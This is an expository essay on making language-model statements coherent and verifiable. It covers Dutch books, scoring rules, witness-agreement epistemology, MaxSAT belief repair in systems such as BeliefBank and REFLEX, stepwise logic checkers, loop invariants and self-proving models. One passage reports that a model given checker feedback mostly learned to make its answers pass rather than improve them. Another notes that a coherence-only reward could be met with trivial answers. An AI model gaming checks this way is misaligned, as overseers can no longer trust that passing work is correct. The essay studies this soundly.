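Checking small groups of statements takes much less computation. A hundred statements contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each group of three has at most eight combinations of true and false. A computer can check all of these quickly if the individual statements are short. Dragonevskiy shows that when a bettor can only use groups up to a given size, the largest available profit never falls as that size increases. A model can pass every check on pairs and still fail on a group of three. Suppose it gives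 "rain with wind" 0.4, "rain without wind" 0.3 and "rain" 0.8. Any two of these probabilities are coherent, but the first two should add up to the third. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each kind of rain and sells a third of a ticket on "rain" makes about 0.033 in every possible case.

Designers can also choose questions that keep the full table small. Andrews suggests dividing the possible outcomes into a few cases and asking about combinations of them. For example, dividing tomorrow's temperature into four ranges gives a table with four rows, no matter how many questions there are about combinations of those ranges.

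### A certain improvement, but a small one

Making probabilities coherent can reduce their error even when nobody knows the right answer. A common measure of error is the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The total errors in the rain example are as follows.

| | Error of 0.7 and 0.5 | Error of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
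| It rains | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| It doesn't rain | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair's error is 0.02 lower in both cases. De Finetti proved a general result of this kind for squared error, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2009) extended it to a broad class of error measures called proper scoring rules. Under a proper rule, people expect the lowest penalty if they report the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes that an event has probability 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 from reporting 0.65. The absolute difference between probability and outcome isn't proper, because reporting 0.65 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

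According to the theorem, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a strictly lower penalty in every row, and no coherent set has an alternative that does at least as well in every row. The theorem requires that the penalty for the whole set be the sum of the penalties for the individual statements, and that the scoring rule be continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) restates the theorem with both conditions explicit.

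The proof for squared error is geometric. Each set of probabilities is a point in space, with one coordinate for each statement. Each row of the table is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. The coherent sets are the weighted averages of the row points, and they form a solid shape with no dents. Moving a point from outside this shape to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every point in the shape, including every row. The squared error falls by at least the square of the distance moved. In the rain example both coordinates move by 0.1, so the gain is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Dragonevskiy points out that the same argument works if a checker enforces only the constraints on small groups, so checks that need little computation also guarantee an improvement.

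For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a different measure of separation. The theorem guarantees that a better coherent set exists for each rule, but that set can differ from rule to rule. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, the best repair of 0.7 and 0.5 is about 0.604 and 0.396.

The guarantee also compares a set of probabilities only with its own repaired version, and the improvement can be small. In the rain example, the repair removes less than 6% of the error if it rains and less than 3% if it doesn't. A second model that gives rain 0.1 and no rain 0.9 is coherent, but if it rains, its error is 1.62, nearly five times that of the incoherent model. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor could construct a Dutch book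 against this forecaster, but ordinary bets would win a lot of money.

A model in training need not move to the nearest coherent pair of answers. It could remove the Dutch book by answering 0.5 to both questions about rain, or by answering 1 and 0. A reward for coherence alone would score both pairs equally.

### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

The dominance theorem concerns how to repair probabilities that don't fit together. Philosophers have debated whether statements that already fit together are more likely to be true for that reason. They call this fit coherence, and they usually mean that the statements support each other, so that each is more probable if the others are true. This is a stronger condition than being consistent or obeying the laws of probability. "Today is Sunday" and "copper conducts electricity" are consistent, but neither makes the other more likely.

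Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by their mutual support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, any such theory must immediately face the isolation objection. Mutual support is a relation among beliefs, so it is hard to see why it should be evidence about the world outside them. For every well-connected system of beliefs, there may also be another that is just as well connected and contradicts it. The three largest consistent sets of library statements were a small example. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, observes that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality.

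Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, such as what people spontaneously take themselves to see or remember. Agreement then only has to strengthen evidence that already has some connection to the world. In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis illustrated how strong this effect could be with the example of several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. They could have told so many different false stories that they would be very unlikely to all choose the same one by chance, so the story is probably true.

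*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* uses an example with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose each witness has a 20% chance of having seen the crime and otherwise names a suspect at random. A witness then names Smith with probability 28% if he is guilty and 8% if he is not. One witness who names Smith raises the probability that he is guilty from 10% to 28%. A second raises it to 58%, and a third to 83%.

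This calculation assumes that each witness is at least slightly reliable and that the witnesses are independent, meaning that once we know whether Smith is guilty, one report does not change the probability of another. (Before we know, one report naming Smith should make us expect more such reports.) If the second witness has a 50% chance of simply repeating the first, two reports raise the probability of guilt only to 32%. If the second witness always repeats the first, the second report leaves it at 28%.

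Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility even if no witness had any alone. Michael Huemer and Olsson later proved that this is false under the usual definition of independence, so Lewis was right that agreement can only amplify credibility the witnesses already have. If each witness is as likely to name Smith when he is innocent as when he is guilty, then any number of independent witnesses are just as likely to all name him whether he is innocent or guilty. A 10% probability of guilt therefore stays at 10% even if a thousand of them agree.

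### The impossibility results

Statements from independent and somewhat reliable witnesses are not always more likely to be true when they support each other more. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that this holds for every measure of mutual support, even when the witnesses' reliability and the initial probability that all the statements are true stay the same.

The argument compares two sets of three statements, as does the following example, which uses invented numbers. The "linked" statements tend to be true or false together, while the "rival" statements usually exclude one another. Each statement has its own witness. A weak witness is twice as likely to report a statement when it is true as when it is false, and a strong witness is ten times as likely.

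| | Linked statements | Rival statements |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability that all three are true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one is false | 20% | 0% |
| Exactly two are false | 0% | 90% |
| All three are false | 70% | 0% |
| Probability that all are true, given three weak witnesses | 35% | 31% |
| Probability that all are true, given three strong witnesses | 83% | 92% |

The linked statements support each other more than the rival statements do by any ordinary standard. One common measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is, which gives 0.33 for the linked set and 0.10 for the rival set. With weak witnesses, the linked set is also more likely to be true. But with strong witnesses, who seldom make even one mistake, the rival set is more likely to be true, because it could be false only after two mistakes, while one could make the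 linked set false. A measure that ranked the rival set higher would fail with weak witnesses, so no measure that depends only on the statements can be right in both cases.

In 2005, Olsson proved a related result for cases where we can revise our opinion of the witnesses based on their reports. Suppose two witnesses name the same suspect, and each either knows the truth or guesses. If each has a 10% chance of knowing, their agreement makes the suspect's guilt 60% likely when there were two suspects, but only 33% likely when there were ten. If each has a 50% chance of knowing, the figures are 90% and 93%, so the order reverses. Agreement on one suspect out of ten is less likely to happen by chance, but that suspect was also less likely to be guilty beforehand. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses are to know the truth.

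Coherentists have replied in several ways. Paul Thagard rejects the use of probability and defines coherence in terms of explanation. His theory still gives reports of observations some acceptability of their own, so it doesn't make agreement sufficient either. Huemer, who had earlier argued against BonJour, now thinks that the proofs define independence badly. Using a different definition, he shows that agreement between individually useless reports could raise the probability of what they say, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he doesn't show that it must. Others want to hold more factors fixed when comparing sets of statements. That may preserve the link between support and truth, but if they fix enough factors, the link holds by definition.

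A more modest reply is that mutual support can be a useful guide to truth even if it sometimes misleads. Roche argues in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* that coherence implies some increase in the probability of truth, though the increase may be slight. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) tested four measures of coherence on randomly generated sets of two to seven statements. All four were better than chance at telling all-true sets from the rest, although none was close to perfect. Hartmann and Trpin required each statement to be made more probable by some true piece of evidence, because fairy tales are also highly coherent.

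This last reply seems right to the extent that the condition holds. For example, it gives a reason to take agreement among scientific measurements seriously, since each has some connection to what it measures. A checker given only a set of statements can't determine whether they have any connection to what they describe.

### Statements from a single model

Statements produced by the same language model are not independent evidence. Within a single answer, earlier statements can influence later ones. Asking each question in a separate session removes this influence, but a mistaken idea in the model can still affect many of its answers. Repeating a question may add almost no new evidence. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of one model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

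A popular misconception can produce as much agreement among a model's statements as a well-known fact. The model learned from millions of authors, and agreement among its statements sometimes reflects agreement among many people, but authors also copy one another. Even separate models share many errors, as Kohli's nine judges did.

Agreement within one model can still be evidence that its statements are correct, because partial dependence weakens the evidence without removing it. If a model calculates a total by two different methods and gets the same number, a slip in one calculation would probably have made the totals differ. The agreement is less informative if both calculations start from the same wrong figure. A contradiction reveals an error whether or not the statements are independent.

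Training a model to agree with itself can make its agreement even less informative. Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable witnesses could serve the truth by getting together to make their stories match. In the example with ten suspects, suppose the two witnesses are two answers from one model, and training makes the second answer more likely to simply repeat the first. The answers would agree more often, although the model had learned nothing new about the crime. Two answers naming Smith would become weaker evidence, until they counted for no more than one answer alone.

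## Experiments in which a solver picks a consistent set of statements

Researchers can also get consistent statements without retraining the model, by correcting its answers afterwards. The model produces many statements, each with a confidence. A person, a database or another model supplies the logical relations among them, such as that two statements together imply a third. A solver then changes some answers from true to false, or from false to true, until the set breaks no relation, and it chooses the changes that cost least. (Other researchers build the relations into the model's training.)

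This task is weighted MaxSAT, a version of the satisfiability problem in which every answer and every relation has a weight. The solver looks for the assignment of true and false that minimizes the total weight of the answers and relations it violates. A relation gets an infinite weight if it must hold and a finite weight if it only usually holds, so the solver can violate the second kind when satisfying it would make the total higher.

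Suppose a model gives "penguins are birds" a probability of 0.95, "all birds fly" 0.6 and "penguins fly" 0.1. If we count anything above 0.5 as true, the first two statements are true and the third is false, but the first two imply the third. At least one answer has to change. A natural penalty for changing an answer is its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of that answer's probability to the probability of the opposite answer. For "penguins are birds", this is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94.

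| Change | Cost | Cost if "all birds fly" has probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject "penguins are birds" | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Reject "all birds fly" | **0.41** | 4.60 |
| Accept "penguins fly" | 2.20 | **2.20** |

Adding log-odds corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so if the three answers are independent apart from the rule that connects them, the repair with the smallest total log-odds is also the most probable combination that obeys the rule.

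The repair with the lowest penalty correctly rejects "all birds fly". If the model had given that statement a probability of 0.99, the repair would instead accept that penguins fly, making the answers consistent but leaving two of them false instead of one. The result switches once the probability of "all birds fly" passes 0.9, because it then exceeds the probability the model gives to penguins not flying.

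A theorem shows that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set always reduces their squared error. For 0.95, 0.99 and 0.1, the nearest coherent set is 0.67, 0.71 and 0.38, and the move reduces the error from 0.99 to 0.76. But MaxSAT has to choose between true and false for each statement, and no theorem guarantees that its choices reduce the number of mistakes.

### Rules from a database

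*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) tried this procedure on Macaw, a question-answering model. The dataset has 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, such as "a poodle is a dog", and Macaw answered yes or no to each with a confidence score. The 2,612 rules came from outside the model. Most were implications, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", which the researchers took from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and filtered by hand. The rest ruled out belonging to two sibling categories at once, such as birds and fish.

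Kassner and colleagues measured consistency by taking the rules whose "if" half the system accepted and calculating the share whose "then" half it also accepted. The solver raised this share from 72.5% to 96.0%. It also raised F1, a measure of accuracy, from 69.3% to 85.8%. F1 combines the share of true statements that the system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true.

One reason for the large gain is that Macaw accepted too many statements. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted both that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate, which violates a rule that nothing can be both. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because Macaw also accepted that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have broken other rules.

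The accuracy figures probably overstate the benefit. Kassner and colleagues labelled some of the statements by hand and then used the same rules to derive labels for others. An answer that obeyed the rules was therefore more likely to match its label.

They also tried adding Macaw's earlier answers to each new question, without using the solver. Adding three randomly chosen answers about the same animal or plant raised F1 to 77.8%, but consistency stayed at about 72%. Choosing earlier answers that would clash with a wrong new one raised F1 to 79.5% and consistency to 81.0%. Combining this method with the solver raised F1 to 86.6% and consistency to 97.0%.

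The solver sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones, as in the penguin example. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and under several weak rules such traits counted as evidence that an animal is a cat. Together these rules outweighed the correct answer, so the solver marked "a rat is a cat" as true.

### Rules from language models

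Hand-filtered rules are impractical for open-ended questions, so later systems had language models supply the relations. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 whether everyday claims were true. The method is named after Socrates's way of questioning people to draw out what they already believe. For the claim "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", GPT-3 has to complete both "True, because" and "False, because". One completion might be that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek.

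Each reason then becomes a new claim, and GPT-3 generates reasons for and against it. A branch stops when GPT-3 gives opposite answers to a claim and its negation, which suggests its answer is settled. The method deletes branches that don't reach such a claim within two levels. A MaxSAT solver then picks truth values for the remaining claims, including the original one.

A separate, much smaller language model supplied the relations by judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. When Jung and colleagues derived the relations from GPT-3's own probabilities instead, accuracy on Com2Sense, a test of common sense, fell from 72.5% to 65.6%. Asking GPT-3 directly gave 58.1%. On CSQA 2.0, the full method raised accuracy from 54.1% to 69.5%, compared with 60.8% for the best competing prompting method. On CREAK, the full method raised accuracy from 60.3% to 85.2%, compared with 75.4%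 for the best competing prompting method.

This experiment's closest measure of consistency is a score on pairs of similar claims with opposite correct answers, such as that Barack Obama has daughters and that he has none. On CREAK's contrasting claims, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.4%. On Com2Sense, Jung and colleagues report that the method judged 75.0% of the claims correctly and got both claims right in 68.7% of the pairs. If the two scores cover the same pairs, they imply that the method gave opposite answers, as it should, in about 87% of pairs, but that both answers were wrong in about 19% of all pairs.

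*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that had one model write the rules as well as the answers. For each option in a multiple-choice question, REFLEX asked the model for statements that would imply it, then for statements that would imply those. It also asked how confident the model was in each statement and implication. The researchers themselves added only general rules, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true and that a question should have one answer. The resulting networks averaged more than 350 nodes per question.

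| System and test | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, animals and plants | 72.5% | 96.0% | 69.3% (F1) | 85.8% (F1) |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX removed most of the inconsistencies, but its net gain in accuracy was about five correct answers out of 1,623. The comparison with BeliefBank isn't controlled, because the models, questions and scores all differ, but the source of the rules probably explains part of the difference in results. BeliefBank's rules contained knowledge that Macaw lacked or failed to use, whereas REFLEX could only weigh one model's outputs against each other.

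Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the solver failed to correct a false statement, often because the model had given it high confidence. For example, the model gave high confidence to the statements that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir can always provide fresh water. It had correctly labeled false the statement that river deltas can always provide fresh water, but the solver changed that label to make it consistent with the other two statements. In about another 30%, the model had not generated a rule needed to reach the correct answer.

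About 10% involved bad rules. In one case, the model inferred from "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement" that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. The consistency score counts obeying such a rule as a success.

Systems from 2026 extend the procedure to longer conversations and documents. The system in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks each new answer against all the earlier ones. If they conflict, it uses the solver to find a subset of the statements that can't all be true, such as A, B and C in the library example. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) also tries to keep as many claims as possible. Because writing symbolic rules for open-ended claims is often impractical, it uses a language model to judge consistency, which gives up the main advantage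 of a fixed checker.

### Checking each step of an argument

A consistent set of statements may contain a conclusion that doesn't follow from the rest. More recent systems therefore check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, one step at a time. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with the question of whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

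One step in the argument is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". VeriCoT processes it as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into logic.
2. Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as true and false, tests whether the step contradicts the earlier statements or follows from them. Here it does neither, because nothing yet connects ages to years of birth.
3. The language model proposes a missing premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.
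4. Z3 confirms that the premise is consistent with the earlier statements, and that with it the step follows.

The argument passes if every step follows in this way. If the step were changed to "at most 15", it would fail because it doesn't follow from the premise, which only sets an upper limit of 18. Feng and colleagues say that the premise would contradict the changed step, but an age of 15 or less is consistent with the premise. A test of consistency alone would therefore miss the failure.

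VeriCoT was tested on arguments written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. ProofWriter's questions are about small sets of stated facts and rules, BioASQ's are about biomedicine, and SARA's are about US tax law. The accuracy of failed arguments in the table is calculated from the other published figures.

| Test | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among those that failed |
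|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing was good evidence of a correct answer on ProofWriter but weak evidence on BioASQ, where three quarters of the arguments failed even though most of them led to correct answers. This may be because ProofWriter questions state the facts and rules they depend on, while biomedical arguments often rely on unstated knowledge.

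Almost all the passes depended on premises that the language model had added. When it added none, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Another language model judged 84% to 93% of the added common-sense premises acceptable, but that isn't a check by fixed rules. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the translated argument follows from the translated premises, and that the translation or the premises may be wrong.

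The researchers then showed the model why its arguments had failed and asked it to revise them. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On SARA, the pass rate rose from 15.2% to 25.2% and accuracy from 80.0% to 81.4%. The model had mostly learned to present its answers in a form that passed rather than to find better ones.

Feng and colleagues also trained a smaller model on arguments that had passed. Its accuracy was 1.2 points higher on BioASQ and 3.8 points higher on ProofWriter than with training on randomly chosen arguments, but its own arguments passed no more often. Further training to prefer passing arguments over failing ones raised the pass rate by about four points on each test and changed accuracy by less than one point.

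Unlike VeriCoT, which runs after the model has finished, *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it. If a step scores too low, LogicTrack gives the model a short description of the problem, and the model tries again from there. Across eight tests, this raised the average accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, from 70.7% to 78.5%. The share of its answers that were both correct and fully verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%.

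More steps passed the check on most tests, but accuracy did not always improve. On LogiQA, a test of reading and logic, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that failed the check fell from 46.3% to 16.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 61.9% to 54.6%. On ProofWriter, the share of failed steps fell less, from 37.5% to 23.8%, while accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9%.

Hu and colleagues also tested the parts of LogicTrack's score separately on SARA, where GPT-4o-mini started at 60.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 71.0% when they checked only whether the premises were acceptable and consistent, and to 73.2% when they checked only whether each step followed. Using both checks also gave 73.2%. Since either check alone produces most of the gain, some of the benefit may come just from letting the model try again.

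*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler system that checks only consistency, and applies it to puzzles about which person owns which pet or lives in which house. The model makes one claim at a time, such as that Alice has the cat. A fixed program then removes the cat from everyone else's list of possible pets, assigns the remaining pet to anyone with only one left, and rejects any claim that leaves someone with no possible pet. The program doesn't check that a claim follows from the clues, so it can accept an invented claim that happens to fit the earlier ones.

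Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, solved 12 of 14 puzzles with this check. It solved all 14 when the program also pointed out the open question with the fewest remaining possibilities. In a separate comparison, the model scored 72% with the check alone and 100% with these hints alone. The main obstacle was choosing what to work on next, and with the hints, the program rarely had to reject the model's claims. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved none of the 14, but that baseline looks unreliable because the same model solved two of the easy puzzles when it answered immediately.

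All the systems that use general logic depend on the model's translation into logic. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) points out that a solver may give a valid result for the wrong problem if the model omits a premise or reverses an implication. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a partial safeguard that translates each step in two ways and flags the step if the versions conflict, but this can miss a misreading that affects both versions. The method in *Prove What You Can* (2026) leaves out derivations it can't translate, so being unverified doesn't count against them.

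### Discarding claims about a program

The translation problem mostly disappears when the statements are about a computer program, because programs already have a precise meaning. To prove that a program with a loop is correct, a verifier usually needs an invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Good invariants are hard to find but fairly easy to check. Houdini, a procedure that Cormac Flanagan and Rustan Leino published in 2001, starts with many candidate invariants and discards those that fail the check.

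For example, a program might set n to 0 and then add 2 on every pass through a loop. The guesses might be "n is even", "n is not 7", "n is below 100" and "n is below 1,000". All four are true at the start. Houdini assumes that all four hold before a pass and tests whether each still holds afterwards.

"Below 100" fails, because 98 becomes 100. "Below 1,000" survives this round, because Houdini's check still includes the assumption that n was below 100 before the pass. The next round drops that assumption, and "below 1,000" fails because 998 becomes 1,000. "n is even" and "not 7" survive every round. "Not 7" survives only because "n is even" rules out 5 as the previous value of n.

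The surviving guesses support one another and are also true. They hold at the start, and if they hold before a pass they hold after it, so they hold however many passes the program makes. They differ from a coherent novel because Houdini also tests every guess against the program's starting values and instructions. There is only one largest set of survivors, because combining two sets that each satisfy the test gives another set that satisfies it, whereas the library statements had three largest consistent sets.

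Bad guesses therefore only waste computing time. *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016) makes this point and recommends guessing aggressively. It also shows that Houdini can discard true guesses. If "n is even" had not been on the list, "n is not 7" would have failed because Houdini could not have ruled out n being 5.

*Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) adapts Houdini to filter guesses from a language model. The adapted version also discards guesses with syntax errors. The remaining guesses can still be too weak to prove what the programmer wants. For example, "n is even" and "n is not 7" don't show that n is never negative. In that case the procedure reports failure, and the model has to supply better guesses.

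### Testing physical laws against a theory

Scientific laws fall between everyday statements and programs. Scientists can write many of them as equations, but only measurements can show whether the equations are true. One difficulty is that formulas fitted to data contain numbers that are seldom exactly right. For the magnetic moment of a circling charge, which is qvr/2, AI-Descartes, the system that fits formulas to data and then compares them with a background theory, found 0.5022qvr, which no correct theory implies.

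The theorem prover therefore also checks whether the theory implies the formula for some value of the constant. In *AI Descartes* (2021), Cornelio and colleagues report this test on five formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The theory implied one of them exactly as fitted, and the other four only when the constants were allowed to vary. When several theories compete, the system can also measure how far each one is from the formulas that fit the data, and choose the closest.

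AI-Descartes uses the theory only after it has found its formulas. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) presents AI-Hilbert, a system that searches for a law that fits the data and follows from the theory at the same time, so it needs less data. Both the theory and the law must consist of polynomials, which are expressions built from variables and numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication.

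AI-Hilbert also produces a certificate that the law follows. Suppose the theory says that force is mass times acceleration, F − ma = 0, and that power is force times speed, P − Fv = 0. The proposed law is that power equals mass times acceleration times speed, P − mav = 0. The certificate is the identity

P − mav = (P − Fv) + v × (F − ma).

The checker multiplies out the right-hand side and confirms that it equals the left. In the theory, both brackets are zero, so the left-hand side must be zero too. The checker doesn't need to know any physics or do the hard part, which is finding the multiplier v.

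Theories can also contain inequalities, such as that a mass is never negative. The certificate then includes further terms, each a sum of squares multiplied by a quantity that is never negative under the theory. Sums of squares are never negative either, so the identity can prove that an expression is at least zero. Under certain conditions, a theorem called the Positivstellensatz guarantees that such certificates exist. They may be very long, so AI-Hilbert limits their degree, the highest power they contain. With that limit and a correct theory, the search takes polynomial time.

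Cory-Wright and colleagues used AI-Hilbert to derive known laws, including Kepler's third law of planetary motion and Einstein's formula for how motion slows clocks. The proofs depend on the background theory being correct. If someone replaced the first axiom with the false claim that force is mass times speed, the identity

P − mv² = (P − Fv) + v × (F − mv)

would be an equally valid certificate for a false law. Data can reveal the mistake. For a 2-kilogram cart moving at 3 metres per second and accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, the false law predicts 18 watts, while the correct figure is 6.

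If the theory contains both the true and the false axiom, AI-Hilbert can drop the false one by searching for the subset of axioms that best explains the data. This resembles MaxSAT, except that the choice of what to reject is based on measurements instead of a model's confidence. The search becomes harder because the number of subsets doubles with each added axiom. If the best law still doesn't follow exactly, perhaps because the theory lacks an axiom, AI-Hilbert gives only an approximate certificate, which shows that the law is close to something the theory implies.

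A theory's axioms can also be so contradictory that no values satisfy them all. Every equation then follows from them, so a certificate for a particular law is worthless. AI-Hilbert can prove the contradiction in such cases, but it has no comparable way to detect a false axiom that is consistent with the others and with all the data. Measurements of slow-moving objects, for example, would not reveal that Newton's laws fail near the speed of light.

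## Experiments in which a logic or arithmetic checker grades a model during training

A solver that repairs a model's answers doesn't change the model, so it has to run again for every new set of questions. The alternative is to run the checker during training. The model writes an answer along with the steps, proof or program that the checker needs. The checker's result becomes a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Gupta and Joshi survey this procedure.

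The training program needs only the checker's verdicts, not the details of how the checker works. Whenever the checker accepts an output, the program can adjust the model's parameters by a small multiple of the gradient (the direction and rate of steepest increase) of the logarithm of that output's probability. Averaged over many outputs, these adjustments point in the direction that most increases the model's overall chance of passing, because the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. The factor p comes from sampling, since an output with probability p turns up a fraction p of the time.

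As with Blum and Kannan's program checkers, acceptance is evidence only for the answer that passed, not for the model as a whole, and the strength of that evidence depends on how rarely the checker accepts false claims. Even a small error rate can matter a lot if the model is usually wrong. Suppose a checker accepts each false claim with probability 1%, and a model answers only 1 in 1,000 hard questions correctly. Out of 100,000 answers, the checker would accept the 100 correct ones and about 999 false ones, so 91% of the accepted answers would be false. Letting the model retry after each rejection also increases the chance that a false claim is accepted, to 63% over 100 false attempts. If the checker's errors come only from its random choices, it can test each claim three times with fresh random choices and accept only claims that pass all three, which reduces the 1% to one in a million.

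### A model that proves its arithmetic

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers (the largest whole number that divides both) and to prove the answer correct. They call a model self-proving if a fixed checker usually accepts its answers after an interactive proof. For this task, the proof is a single message containing two multipliers.

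The model should give 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, along with the multipliers 1 and −1. The checker confirms that 53 divides both numbers, since 212 is 4 × 53 and 159 is 3 × 53. It then uses the multipliers to confirm that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

The checker needs both tests because a wrong answer can pass either one alone. The number 106 equals 2 × 212 − 2 × 159, but it doesn't divide 159. The number 1 divides both 212 and 159, but no whole-number multipliers give 1, because every such combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. Together the tests reject every wrong answer, whatever model produced it, and they involve no random choices.

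The models were small, with 6.3 million parameters, and were trained only on this task, with numbers up to 10,000. Amit and colleagues compared several ways to train them. In transcript learning, the model learns to reproduce examples that contain two numbers, their greatest common divisor and a valid pair of multipliers. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those that the checker accepts. This method can therefore reward proofs that differ from the examples. For 212 and 159, the multipliers −2 and 3 also give 53.

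The third method, annotated transcript learning, adds intermediate steps to the examples. Euclid's algorithm finds the multipliers by repeated division. For 46 and 39, it produces the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1, and ends with −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. The model learns to write out some of these steps before the multipliers, and a simple program removes them before the proof goes to the checker.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers that convinced the checker |
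|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model gave correct answers far more often than it could prove them correct. The checker rejected 39.7% of its answers, but about 97% of those were correct. Rejection was therefore weak evidence of an error, although acceptance established that an answer was correct. Even with annotated training, about 65% of the rejected answers were correct.

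The effect of reinforcement learning is hard to measure from these results. Judging by the table, it started from a model that convinced the checker 60.3% of the time, but elsewhere Amit and colleagues give the starting figure as 40% or 48%. Reinforcement learning took more than a month on one graphics processor, while an annotated run took about 75 minutes. The annotated models didn't simply copy the algorithm, because they proved more answers than the algorithm could finish within the number of steps shown in training.

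The 96.0% is an average over pairs of numbers like those in training, and the rate could be much lower for other pairs. The checker's guarantee holds for every pair. Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning works under simplifying assumptions that neural networks generally don't meet. In their result, the number of examples that is enough for learning grows with the square of the proof's length, so short proofs help the model as well as the checker.

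Euclid's algorithm always finds both the greatest common divisor and the multipliers, so this task doesn't require a neural network. The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce certificates for a task where people already knew what the certificate should be. Each new task would need its own checker and, with the current method, its own model.

### Logical rules as a penalty

When a rule is a logical formula, training can use the formula directly instead of a checker's verdict. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) turns the formula into a loss, a number that training tries to minimize. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, assuming each statement is independently true with the probability the model gives it.

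Suppose a model gives "an albatross is a bird" probability 0.9 and "an albatross has wings" probability 0.6. The rule that birds have wings fails only if the first statement is true and the second is false, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.64, and the loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. Raising the probability of "has wings" by 0.01 would reduce the loss by about 0.014, while lowering that of "is a bird" by 0.01 would reduce it by about 0.006. Training makes both changes. A model that gave "is a bird" probability 0 for everything would have zero loss on this rule.

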